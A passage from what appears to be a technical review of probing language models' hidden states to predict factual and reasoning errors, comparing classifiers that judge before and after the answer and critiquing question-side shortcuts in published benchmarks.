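On MMLU, a classifier given only the question scored above 90% for fourteen of the fifteen models, and for about half of them it scored slightly higher than when it was also given the answer. Some scores stayed high when the classifier had no access to the last three tokens of the question. Llama2-7B's went from 91.9% to 91.7%, and Llama2-13B-chat's from 93.9% to 92.1%. Others fell considerably, as Llama3-8B's did from 94.0% to 77.3%.

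Alnuhait and colleagues conclude that a classifier can often predict an error before the model has finished reading the question. This may be a result of how they prepared the data. They removed the choices from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. A question that begins "Which of the following statements" makes little sense without the statements, and a model is very unlikely to reproduce the right one word for word. A classifier could therefore predict failure from those opening words, whatever the model knows about the subject. The paper doesn't report how many such questions remained, but they would explain why including the end of the question or the answer didn't improve the predictions much.

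Some of the results are also erratic. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, accuracy was 89.7% with one token removed, 70.7% with two and 90.8% with three. Removing a third token can't restore information, so the drop at two must come from how the classifier was fitted or applied. The near-tie on MMLU is therefore poor evidence that judging early doesn't reduce accuracy.

### When the question beats the answer

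In some tests, the pre-hoc classifier outperformed the post-hoc one. FacLens, which Wang and colleagues presented at the same conference, uses the hidden state of the last prompt token, taken from the middle layer in the recommended version. They compared it with SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for finished statements, which they applied to the middle-layer hidden states of each model's own responses.

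The test covered four models and three question sets. The share of wrong answers ranged from 48.2%, for LLaMA-3-8B on Natural Questions, to 86.2%, for Qwen2-1.5B on PopQA. FacLens's AUC was 0.87 to 0.90 on PopQA, 0.85 to 0.86 on EntityQuestions (another template-based set), and 0.69 to 0.72 on Natural Questions. It beat SAPLMA in most of the twelve combinations of model and question set. Wang and colleagues show SAPLMA's scores only in a plot and describe the two methods as competitive, so the margins were probably small.

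They attribute the result to irrelevant material in the responses. When asked for Taylor Swift's occupation, a model correctly writes that she is a singer-songwriter, then continues with her date of birth and philanthropy. By the end of the response, the hidden state may reflect her philanthropy more than her occupation. Substring matching adds to the problem because a wrong date of birth would not change the label, even if a classifier detected the mistake.

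This result is consistent with the guarantee for post-hoc classifiers, because SAPLMA doesn't read the last prompt token. Reading the hidden state at "singer-songwriter", or giving one classifier both positions, would be a fairer test of what the answer adds. The comparison does show that a post-hoc classifier can lose its advantage by reading the wrong part of a long reply.

FacLens also depends on more than the names in a question. As with KEEN, a name alone doesn't specify which fact the model needs. When Wang and colleagues gave FacLens only the hidden state of a name's last token, AUC for LLaMA-2-7B fell from 0.887 to 0.835 on PopQA and from 0.695 to 0.612 on Natural Questions.

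In a trial with 22 volunteers and 680 questions of their own, FacLens was right on 71.0% of the questions, wrong on 18.7% and undecided on the rest. When it made a prediction, it was right 79% of the time. The paper doesn't report how often the models answered correctly, so this figure has no baseline. Many of the mistakes involved recurring events. For example, FacLens predicted that LLaMA-2-7B would correctly name the winner of the women's volleyball tournament at the 2004 Olympics, but the model named the United States instead of China. Because the Olympics are a familiar subject, this may be the kind of error that Cheang and colleagues found hard to predict from the prompt. After the model has answered, anyone can find the error by looking up the winner.

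### Two studies from 2026

In August 2026, Mrykhin and Malykh reported that a pre-hoc classifier with a better method can beat a post-hoc one. Their Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP) insert a few extra vectors into the model's input, usually at the beginning. These vectors are the same length as those for ordinary tokens but don't correspond to any word. The frozen model processes the extended input, and a linear probe reads one of the resulting hidden states.

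Training adjusts both the probe's weights and the inserted vectors, so the vectors shift that hidden state in ways that make errors easier to detect. With ten vectors and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a probe with a constant term has 45,057 parameters. Fitting them is much slower than fitting an ordinary probe, because every step runs the whole model. Training took about 85 minutes for an 8-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, and about 27 hours for a 32-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. The method also tests something different from an ordinary probe, because the hidden states it reads differ from those the model computes for the original prompt.

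Mrykhin and Malykh tested three Qwen3 models on TriviaQA, GSM8K and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and measured AUROC. They don't report the share of wrong answers. On TriviaQA, PEP applied after the answer had a higher AUROC than a linear probe applied after the answer, at 0.793 to 0.766 for the smallest model and 0.868 to 0.755 for the largest. PEP applied before the answer beat the linear probe applied after it in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set.

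That result compares different methods as well as different positions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of judging early. The pre-hoc scores appear only in a plot, but the published numbers allow a rough bound. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, after the answer, the linear probe scored 0.762 and PEP scored 0.856. If this was one of the eight combinations, pre-hoc PEP scored more than 0.762, so judging early with PEP lowered the score by less than 0.094, and possibly not at all.

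*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, from September 2026, kept the method the same and changed only the position. It fitted linear probes at the last prompt token and at the last answer token, in English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of the two. The errors were misreadings of a supplied passage, not failures to recall a fact. The AUROCs in English were:

| Model | Answers labelled wrong | Last prompt token | Last answer token |
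|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.6% | 0.769 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.5% | 0.771 | 0.837 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.1% | 0.755 | 0.894 |

AUROC was higher at the later position for all three models in all three languages, by 0.015 to 0.043 in Hindi and 0.017 to 0.084 in Hinglish. Most scores in these two languages were above 0.93 at both positions. Those high scores deserve some suspicion, because the grader accepted only 17 of Mistral's 2,242 Hindi answers, and an AUROC based on so few accepted answers is unreliable.

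The grading rule may also have enlarged the gap. It compares the words of the reply with those of the reference answer, using a score called F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference, and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply. An answer counts as correct if its $F_1$ score is at least 0.5. If the reference is "Idaho" and the model writes a correct ten-word sentence containing it, $P$ is 0.1 and $R$ is 1, so $F_1$ is only 0.18 and the answer counts as a hallucination. A probe at the end of the answer can detect the reply's length, which a probe on the prompt has to predict. Mistral had the lowest share of accepted English answers and the largest gap, which would fit with correct but wordy replies. A correct English answer to a Hindi question would also be marked wrong, because it would share no words with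 a Hindi reference.

The study mainly tested whether probes trained on one language work on mixed-language text. Probes trained on English scored 0.876 to 0.917 on Hinglish at the last prompt token and 0.924 to 0.939 at the last answer token. Probes trained on Hindi scored 0.939 to 0.953 and 0.963 to 0.991 at the same positions. Probes therefore still scored higher after the answer when the language changed. The Hinglish was artificial, made by replacing Hindi words with English ones from a dictionary, which may have made the transfer easier.

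The two studies' findings are compatible, though they seem to disagree about whether waiting helps. The same linear probe did better at the later position every time, but a stronger classifier before the answer can still outperform a weaker one after it. FactCheckmate's results also fit this pattern. If its scores for right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, its average accuracies on Natural Questions would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.82 and 0.85. That gap is a little smaller than the smallest one in the English results above.

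### Claims inside long answers

Long answers have good post-hoc results but no matching pre-hoc test. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) built probes that judge each claim separately. GPT-4o-mini splits the answer into self-contained statements, such as "Alexander Vovin was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences." A language model then reads each statement, and a probe uses the hidden state at the statement's last token to estimate whether the statement is true. The labels came from automated checks against web searches or Wikipedia.

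The probes were trained on answers about a wide range of topics and tested on biographies of 30 people. AUROC rose slowly with model size, from 0.73 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.74 at 8 billion, 0.75 at 70 billion and 0.76 at 405 billion. The share of true claims rose from 34% at 3 billion parameters to 54% at 8 billion and 71% at 70 billion. Methods that compare many sampled answers did about as well as the probes or worse, and needed up to roughly a hundred times as much computation.

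In a separate check on Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on the first token of each claim scored 0.55 and one on the last token scored 0.80. Most of the useful information therefore appears as the model reads the claim. The first token may be only part of a person's name, whereas a pre-hoc classifier has read the whole request, so this check doesn't test pre-hoc prediction.

Surprisingly, a pre-hoc classifier might do well on this test, even though it gives each biography only a single score. Han and colleagues pooled the claims from all the biographies, so most of the pairs that determine AUROC involve two different people. Take an invented case in which half the biographies are about famous people, with 80% of their claims true, and half are about obscure people, with 20% true. All the biographies have the same number of claims, and a pre-hoc classifier gives each claim the error rate of its biography.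 A false claim about an obscure person paired with a true claim about a famous one makes up 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the pairs, all in the correct order. Ties make up another 0.32 and count half, so

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.64 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.32) = 0.80$$

This is higher than any of the results on the real biographies, although the classifier would do no better than guessing within any one biography. Part of the post-hoc probes' success may come from detecting which people are obscure, and a pre-hoc baseline would show how much. Comparing claims only within the same biography would measure the advantage of waiting until the text is generated. Ranking whole biographies is easier for a pre-hoc classifier, and HALLUCANA came close to SelfCheckGPT on that task.

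### Judging a different model

A classifier built on one model can also judge another model more easily after generation than before, because it can run the finished answer through its own model. Mrykhin and Malykh trained detectors on three sizes of Qwen3 and on Gemma 3 12B, then tested each on the other models' answers to trivia questions. The detector on the largest model usually did best, whichever model had written the answer. Han and colleagues' probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.74 on that model's own claims and 0.77 on those of the 405-billion-parameter model. Whether a claim is true doesn't depend on which model wrote it, so the detector only needs to be built on a model with enough knowledge of the subject.

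A pre-hoc classifier instead has to predict what the other model knows, which its own model's hidden states can't show directly. When Wang and colleagues applied FacLens to the hidden states of a new model without any adaptation, it did poorly. Their method for adapting a probe without new labels makes the two models' features look alike. In the version that tended to work best, the training loss is

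$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \bar z_{\text{old}} - \bar z_{\text{new}} \rVert^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}$$

Here $\bar z_{\text{old}}$ and $\bar z_{\text{new}}$ are the average features from the old and new models, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}$ is the prediction error on the old model's labelled questions. Each training batch uses the same 64 questions for both models, because otherwise the averages could differ just because one batch had harder questions. Using the same questions helped most on Natural Questions, whose real search queries are more varied than template-based questions.

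After adaptation, FacLens worked well on new models, especially those similar in size to the original model. An extra linear layer let it handle hidden states of different lengths.

Wang and colleagues argue that this works because models share the same patterns of knowing and not knowing. Their evidence is a single classifier trained on four models together, which did about as well on each as a separately trained one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because hidden states from different models are easy to tell apart and the joint classifier could have applied a different rule to each model. The successful adaptation is better evidence, since it used none of the new model's answers. But it would also succeed if the models just failed on the same hard questions, in which case the classifier might have learned little about any particular model.

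### Why the gap varies

Two further experiments with FactCheckmate suggest that the small gaps on short answers depend on using one model and one source of questions. In one of them, Alnuhait and colleagues trained a single classifier for Llama2-7B on three question sets together. The accuracies were:

| Test questions | Trained on one set: question only | Trained on one set: with answer | Trained on three sets: question only | Trained on three sets: with answer |
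|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 71.8% | 72.8% | 72.9% | 79.2% |
| MMLU | 91.9% | 91.7% | 69.1% | 82.1% |
| MedMCQA | 72.9% | 77.0% | 59.3% | 75.4% |

The largest gap was 4.1 points with separate training, while the gaps with joint training were 6.3, 13.0 and 16.1 points. On MMLU, the score from the question alone fell by nearly 23 points. A classifier trained on one source can use any pattern in its questions that happens to correlate with errors, but a pattern that works on science exams may fail on medical ones. The finished answer seems to provide information that is more reliable across sources. The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain because these results cover one model and the paper doesn't show that every other setting stayed the same.

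Training on several models together had a similar effect. When Alnuhait and colleagues combined Natural Questions data from three models, the classifier's accuracy for Llama2-7B fell from 71.8% to 69.2% with the question alone but rose from 72.8% to 78.3% with the answer. Data from other models can help a classifier recognize false answers, but it may mislead one that sees only the question, because the same question may be easy for one model and hard for another.

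Waiting until the answer is generated doesn't always help much on unfamiliar kinds of questions either. Mrykhin and Malykh trained post-hoc probes on two of their question sets and tested them on the third. Linear probes scored between 0.51 and 0.57, and PEP between 0.52 and 0.63, little better than guessing.

Judging an answer after generation should be only slightly more accurate when most errors come from a lack of knowledge that is already evident from the question. For example, an obscure name may lower the predicted chance of a correct answer before the model responds, so seeing the invented answer adds little information. The advantage should be larger when the model knows the subject but might still choose the wrong fact, when random sampling determines whether the answer is right, or when a long reply mixes true and false claims. Even then, it depends on how the post-hoc classifier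 uses the answer. In Cheang and colleagues' tests, errors based on a familiar association were also hard to detect by checking whether finished answers agreed, because the model tended to repeat them. Looking up the claim avoids that problem, but none of these experiments compared a pre-hoc classifier with a post-hoc check that could consult outside sources.

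## Whether the classifier reads the model or only the question

Suppose a model gets 70% of history questions wrong but only 30% of science questions. A classifier that gives every history question the same high risk score and every science question the same low one has an AUROC of 0.70 on a test with equal numbers of both. (Among all pairs of one wrong and one right answer, it ranks 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% correctly and ties on 42%, which count half.) That would be a respectable score for a pre-hoc classifier, but it requires no information about which historical facts the model has learned.

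A cue like this, which predicts errors without information about what the particular model has learned, is a question-side shortcut. It works only while the topics and their error rates stay the same, and it misses exceptions. Seo and colleagues give the example of a model that is weak on history but has learned about Abraham Lincoln. A classifier that recognizes only the topic would flag every question about him. If such cues were enough, a small text classifier could do the same job without access to the model's weights, and there would be little reason to read hidden states.

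### Question-side and model-side information

Seo and colleagues divide the information in a hidden state into two parts. The question-side part, $s_Q$, is what any model could extract from the question, such as its topic or format. The model-side part, $s_M$, is specific to the model that will answer, such as whether it has learned the fact. A probe $\phi$ receives both parts mixed together and predicts whether the answer will be correct:

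$$\hat{k} = \phi(s_Q, s_M)$$

They reserve the term "self-awareness" for prediction from $s_M$ alone. By this definition, some tests of self-awareness don't measure it. The SelfAware dataset, for example, asks models to recognize unanswerable questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" The correct label is "unanswerable" for any model or person, so reading comprehension is enough to get it right.

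The two parts are harder to separate when a question involves an obscure name. The name's obscurity is question-side information because it is the same for every model, but it is also a major reason why models lack knowledge. A probe that detects obscurity is therefore detecting something closely related to the model's ignorance, even though the same signal could be obtained from another model.

### Three shortcuts

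Some shortcuts come from incomplete answer keys. In ParaRel, a set of short factual prompts, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics". He also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that correctly answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. Because this grading mistake is systematic, a probe can learn to predict errors on all questions of this kind, and its score would fall if someone corrected the answer key. Questions in Mintaka, another dataset, avoid the problem by including details that leave only one possible answer.

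A second shortcut is the question's topic. Seo and colleagues tested LLaMA-3-8B on ParaRel and found that, in many topics, it got nearly all or nearly none of the questions right, so recognizing the topic was often enough to predict the result.

A classifier can also use the format of a question to predict whether the answer will be correct. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will be right about half the time, whereas a guess at a name or number will almost always be wrong. On Mintaka, LLaMA-3-8B answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly but only 40% of those asking for a number.

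Other cues include whether the answer changes over time, as with "How old is Barack Obama?" Seo and colleagues doubt that anyone could find and remove all the cues by hand, so they developed a way to estimate their combined effect.

### The Approximate Question-side Effect

The method replaces the model's hidden states with a representation from a different model that has little knowledge of its own. Seo and colleagues used sBERT, a network with 22.7 million parameters that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. They gave sBERT each question and trained a small classifier on its output to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier's score is the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). They then trained a classifier of the same design on LLaMA's own hidden states and subtracted:

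$$A(s_M) \approx A(s_Q, s_M) - A(s_Q)$$

Here $A$ is the AUROC or accuracy of a classifier that uses the information in brackets, and AQE is the estimate of $A(s_Q)$. The method assumes that sBERT can recognize topics and formats, and that it encodes too few facts for its gaps in knowledge to resemble LLaMA's.

They applied the method to the original question sets and to versions with fewer shortcuts. The controlled version of ParaRel tested the classifiers on topics absent from training. The HotpotQA version left out questions that ask for a comparison, many of which have only two possible answers. The Mintaka version used new topics and left out yes-or-no and number questions. They also built a set called Explain, which asks for an explanation of a person, place or other subject, and tested the classifiers on new topics there too.

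AUROC starts at 0.5 for guessing, so the last column compares only the parts of the two scores above 0.5.

| Test | Question only (AQE) | Probe on LLaMA-3-8B | Question-only share of the score above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 84% |
| ParaRel, controlled | 0.576 | 0.703 | 37% |
| HotpotQA, original | 0.701 | 0.806 | 66% |
| HotpotQA, controlled | 0.554 | 0.732 | 23% |
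| Mintaka, original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 62% |
| Mintaka, controlled | 0.616 | 0.728 | 51% |
| Explain, original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 56% |
| Explain, controlled | 0.619 | 0.686 | 64% |

(The paper gives a second AQE for HotpotQA, 0.684, but this is identical to its figure for another dataset, HaluEval, and is probably a copying error.)

On the original sets, a classifier with no access to LLaMA accounted for 56% to 84% of the probe's score above chance. Published AUROCs of 0.8 or more on these sets are therefore weak evidence that a model's hidden states contain information about its limits. The probes did worse on the controlled sets but still beat the question-only classifier every time.

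Seo and colleagues report that the gap between the two scores grows when shortcuts are controlled, which suggests that probes then use more model-side information, but this held on only some of the datasets. The gap grew on ParaRel, from 0.06 to 0.13, and on HotpotQA. It hardly changed on Mintaka and fell on Explain, from 0.15 to 0.07. The Explain probe, trained on explanations of books, films, music and sport, evidently learned little about the model that still helped with history and politics. Results for a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model were broadly similar.

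They also tested a much simpler predictor that may be less open to shortcuts. They told the model to answer in one word, then averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens before it chose one. They asked for one word because a normal reply often begins with "The" or repeats the question, which makes the model look confident whether or not it knows the answer. With this instruction, the model's top candidate for a question about the novel *Breaking Dawn* was the start of "Twilight", the name of the series.

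This predictor beat the probe on three of the four controlled sets, with AUROCs of 0.731 on ParaRel, 0.755 on Mintaka and 0.738 on HotpotQA. Seo and colleagues argue that a single number can encode little about a question's topic. That is plausible, but the number could still be higher for some topics or formats, and they didn't calculate an AQE for it.

### Whether the two parts add up

The subtraction is valid only if the contributions of $s_Q$ and $s_M$ add up to the probe's score. Raw scores can't be added this way, because two classifiers that do no better than chance would each score 0.5 and sum to a perfect 1. Counting only the score above 0.5 removes this problem, but the two contributions still don't add up to the probe's.

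Subtracting the question-only AUROC from the combined AUROC can make model-side information look much less useful than it is. Suppose one signal comes from the question and an independent one comes from the model. For each signal, the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. If the centres of the curves are $d$ standard deviations apart, the AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d = 1$, each signal alone has an AUROC of 0.76. The best combination has a distance of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{2}$, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. The model-side signal therefore appears to add only 0.84 − 0.76 = 0.08, although its AUROC alone is 0.26 above chance.

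Overlap between the signals has a similar effect. If the model knows little about a topic, the topic and the model's lack of knowledge predict the same errors, and the subtraction attributes all of that predictive power to the question. The paper presents AQE as a case of Shapley analysis, which divides a result among its contributors. But a full Shapley value would average over both orders, adding model-side information to the question and the question to model-side information. That requires a score for model-side information alone, which nobody knows how to isolate.

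The subtraction may also err in the other direction. If sBERT misses properties of the question that a larger model can detect, such as the obscurity of a name, the subtraction counts them as model-side information.

The result also depends on the metric. On the controlled version of HotpotQA, the probe beats the question-only classifier by 17.8 points in AUROC but only 0.3 points in accuracy (76.3% compared with 76.0%). Accuracy is insensitive here because LLaMA got 71% of the questions wrong, so always predicting "wrong" does nearly as well. But the question-only classifier's accuracy and AUROC are also hard to reconcile. A classifier that beats that rule by 5 points should normally have an AUROC of at least 0.59, not the reported 0.554. The large AUROC advantage on HotpotQA may therefore be partly an error.

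Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, offer an alternative to comparing separate scores. They extend the measure of usable information by Xu and colleagues so that it conditions on a baseline $B$:

$$I_V(R \to Y \mid B) = H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid B, R)$$

$R$ is the representation under test, and each $H_V$ is the lowest average loss that the predictor family can reach with the inputs shown. For pre-hoc prediction, one classifier would receive sBERT's output, and another would receive both that output and the hidden state. The reduction in loss from the first classifier to the second measures what the hidden state adds. Seo and colleagues' probe received only the hidden state, so it may have lacked some information about the question that sBERT had. Conditioning on sBERT's output removes that problem, but any information that both inputs contain still counts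 toward the baseline.

The difference can change a conclusion. Hewitt and colleagues conditioned on a representation of each word by itself and found usable information about parts of speech in deeper layers than earlier methods had suggested.

### Probes compared with an outside embedding

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared probes with a much stronger reader of questions than sBERT. The text embeddings behind their logistic regressions and decision trees came from an OpenAI model and held 3,072 numbers per question. Their difference-of-means probes read the model's own hidden states instead. Every predictor learned from trivia questions only. The tests covered six open models: two from Llama, two from Mistral, Qwen 2.5 7B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model retrained by DeepSeek. Averaging the published AUROCs over the six models gives:

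| Test questions | Probe | Outside embedding, logistic regression | Outside embedding, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.776 | 0.807 | 0.862 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.749 | 0.657 | 0.568 |
| Countries of cities | 0.842 | 0.683 | 0.627 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.665 | 0.613 | 0.554 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.834 | 0.444 | 0.449 |

On new trivia questions, the outside predictors did better than the probe, with decision trees ahead for all six models and logistic regression for five. On the other sets in the table, the probe had the highest average. These results would be expected if the outside predictors had learned which kinds of trivia question cause errors, while the probes had learned something that also applies to other questions. None of the methods worked well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

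The size of the probe's advantage is uncertain because the paper's text and results table disagree. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues write that the probe beat the best baseline by 10 to 22 AUROC points on birth years, 5 to 18 on cities and 4 to 15 on medals. The baselines include asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The scores in the table give leads of about 6 to 12 points on birth years and 7 to 22 on cities. On medals, the probe ranged from 4 points behind for Qwen 2.5 7B to about 10 ahead for Llama 3.3 70B. Both sets of figures put the probe ahead on birth years and cities for every model, but its advantage on medals is much less secure.

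Other results suggest that the probes use information about the model, not only the question. A usable probe can be trained on 160 labelled trivia questions, which is too few to learn the error rates of many separate topics, so the probe is unlikely to rely on a detailed topic shortcut. The probes all worked best at layers near the middle of the network or later. By those layers, the model's recall of a fact is well under way, whereas a simple cue such as format should be available earlier.

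The probe's scores were lowest when a model replied "I don't know", so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that it measures something like confidence. Their examples from Mistral 7B are also consistent with it measuring how familiar the model is with the person in the question. Among the model's correct answers, the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. The answer for A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*, also scored high, but it was wrong by ten years.

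In the same experiments, however, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of the smaller question sets, and most of the resulting directions were nearly at right angles to one another. They conclude that some of these probes had learned cues specific to their dataset. The probe trained on trivia questions transferred best, perhaps because their variety leaves fewer such cues.

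The probe also differs from the outside predictors in two ways, since it uses the model's hidden states and is a simpler classifier than logistic regression or decision trees. The simpler of the two outside predictors transferred better, so some of the probe's advantage may come from its simplicity. A difference-of-means probe on the outside embedding would have tested this. Even if the hidden-state probe still did better, the hidden states of a 70-billion-parameter model might just be a better guide to which questions are hard for everyone.

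### Reading one model to predict another

A stricter test is to train the same kind of probe on another model's hidden states. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model, they trained one probe to predict whether the model would answer correctly from its own hidden states at the last token of the question. They trained other probes to make the same prediction from the hidden states of the other two models and from the output of an 8-billion-parameter embedding model.

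Reading the model's own hidden states gave no reliable advantage on full sets of factual questions. A probe on Gemma's hidden states predicted Gemma's accuracy slightly better than the alternatives did, but Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best outside predictor of the other models' accuracy, so they may be more informative in general. Familiarity with the names and nouns in a question accounted for a substantial part of the performance on factual questions.

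*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) similarly concludes that language models have little self-knowledge that helps them predict whether their answers will be correct. In the paper, a language model trained on the past results of many models predicted the correctness of the others as well as its own, and did better than models trained only to predict their own correctness.

Ashuach and colleagues point out, however, that any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. With this much overlap, a probe that accurately predicts whether Gemma will answer correctly will usually be right about Llama too. A model could therefore contain information about whether its own answers will be correct without giving its probe any advantage over another model's probe on the full set of questions.

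To remove this effect, they tested the same probes only on questions that one model had answered correctly and the other had not. Each model's own probe did better in all nine combinations of model and factual question set. The advantage appeared after the early layers and grew with depth, as expected if it came from recalling facts. There was no such advantage in mathematics.

The advantage is small. In a later comparison that added Qwen-3-32B, it was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC on trivia questions, averaged over layers. The published figures imply that the smaller models' own probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on this subset. The test also handicaps the outside probes, because a sign that Gemma knows the answer helps predict Llama's result on the 80% of questions where they agree but is misleading on every question in this subset, where they disagree. The experiment is good evidence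 that hidden states contain some information specific to the model, but it doesn't show that this information improves predictions much on ordinary questions, where the advantage was close to zero.

### Holding the question fixed

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question also eliminates shortcuts based on the question. Researchers have done this with classifiers that judge complete statements, so the results apply only indirectly to pre-hoc prediction.

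Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the SAPLMA experiments of Azaria and Mitchell and got nearly the same results. They also found that many of the false test sentences were implausible ones that a model would be unlikely to write, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". The tests also included facts that the model might never have learned.

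One of two rebuilt versions of the dataset kept the sentence templates but used false values to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true ones. It also left out facts whose true version had a low probability under the model. At the best layer of LLaMA-2-7B, SAPLMA's average accuracy was 77%, compared with 83% on the original sentences, so it didn't depend entirely on the false statements being implausible.

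The other version used the models' own answers to trivia questions. Servedio and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and had GPT-4o mini grade them. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time, to get cases where it had some knowledge but still made errors. SAPLMA's average accuracy fell to between 55% and 59%, depending on the model and layer, and adjusting the threshold didn't help. Results on two other question sets were similar.

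This selection removes nearly all the question-side information, because every question has about the same share of right and wrong answers. That may explain much of the drop, but these are also the questions on which the model is least certain, so they should be hard to judge in any case. The study covered only LLaMA-2-7B and the older OPT-6.7b. Its design can't be used for pre-hoc classifiers, because every question in the set has a risk of about 0.5 and even a perfect predictor of risk would have almost nothing to rank.

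A classifier that passes this kind of test may still not be detecting truth. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) took one right and one wrong answer to each question and asked the model whether each was correct. When the model misjudged the answers, a direction trained only on correctness tended to score the wrong answers it had endorsed above the right answers it had rejected. This happened in all four models, both when the direction was trained on mathematics questions and tested on film questions and when the subjects were swapped. The probes were picking up information about the model, but that information was closer to the model's opinion of an answer than to whether the answer was true.

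### Controls for a convincing test

To show that a probe reads a model's knowledge of itself, a study needs a strong question-only baseline. sBERT can detect cues such as topic and format, but it may miss general difficulty. A larger embedding model or the hidden states of another language model make stronger baselines. The baseline should use the same kind of classifier as the probe, so that the two differ only in their input. Another classifier should receive both inputs, to show what the tested model's hidden states add.

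The study should also put the same questions to several models. For each pair of models, it should take the questions that only one answers correctly and check how often the model that got it wrong had the higher predicted risk. A score based only on the question is the same for both models, so it can do no better than guessing. The two probes must be calibrated for this comparison, because their raw scores may be on different scales. They must also beat a rule that always picks the weaker model as the wrong one. If the stronger model is correct on 70% of these questions, that rule is right 70% of the time without using any hidden states.

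Finally, the test should include topics and question formats that were absent from training. A classifier can still pass this test without reading the model, because a general cue such as the obscurity of a name can carry over from one topic to another, so the question-only baselines should be tested on the same new topics. On ParaRel, the probe's AUROC was 0.888 on familiar topics, only 0.06 above the question-only baseline. On new topics its AUROC was lower, at 0.703, but it was 0.13 above the baseline, which is better evidence that the probe was reading the model.

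## Predicting success when the model must reason first

When a language model answers a trivia question directly, it may retrieve the fact while reading the question. To solve a mathematics problem, it usually writes out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving its answer, so much of the computation that determines the answer happens after it has read the prompt. A pre-hoc classifier has to predict whether the answer will be correct before this reasoning begins, sometimes thousands of tokens before the answer appears.

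Writing out the steps greatly affects whether a model solves a problem. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B three sets of mathematics problems, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. Of the problems it solved with that prompt, it failed 65% to 87% without it, depending on the set. Most single hidden states from the reasoning don't contain enough information to produce the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested this by copying one such state into a run where the model answered directly, which recovered the answer for 17% of states in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

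Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics, code and logic, where an error may result from a faulty step rather than a missing fact. This evidence is still relevant to factual prediction, because a model can also reason before it names a person or a date.

### A signal in another direction

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes, which were trained on trivia, failed on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, with AUROCs from 0.499 to 0.601 across the six models. The probe for Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest AUROC, although it was the best of the six on trivia. The same probes did well on simple sums such as 5 plus 2, so numbers in the question don't explain the failure.

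The hidden states contain a signal about success on GSM8K, but it lies largely in a different direction from the one that predicts success on trivia. At the same layers, probes trained on GSM8K predicted success or failure on its problems with 65.4% to 67.1% accuracy, while probes trained on trivia scored 50.0% to 50.3%. The models solved between 10.7% and 44.3% of the problems, so scores this close to 50% suggest that the test gave right and wrong answers equal weight. If it did, 66% is a modest but real improvement on guessing.

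The experiment is weaker evidence about written reasoning than it seems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues didn't prompt the models to reason, and Qwen 2.5 7B solved only 36.0% of the problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family solved 68.7% in experiments by Lugoloobi and colleagues. The larger model therefore probably wrote little or no working, and its probe was predicting whether the model could do several steps of arithmetic almost at once.

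### Probes trained on mathematics

Afzal and colleagues did prompt for reasoning. They trained small neural networks on the hidden state of the last prompt token, using 10,000 problems from each set, half of which the model had solved. For comparison, they trained a classifier that used BERT, a small, older language model, to process the text. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test problems, where guessing scores 50%.

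| Model and problems | BERT, before reasoning | Hidden state, before reasoning | Hidden state, 90% through | Hidden state, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, algebra | 53.5% | 60.0% | 65.7% | 69.4% |
| Llama, Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Llama, Chinese school exams | 66.2% | 69.1% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Mistral, algebra | 60.1% | 64.7% | 67.4% | 80.2% |
| Mistral, Olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 75.5% | 75.9% |
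| Mistral, Chinese school exams | 65.5% | 67.1% | 67.6% | 71.4% |

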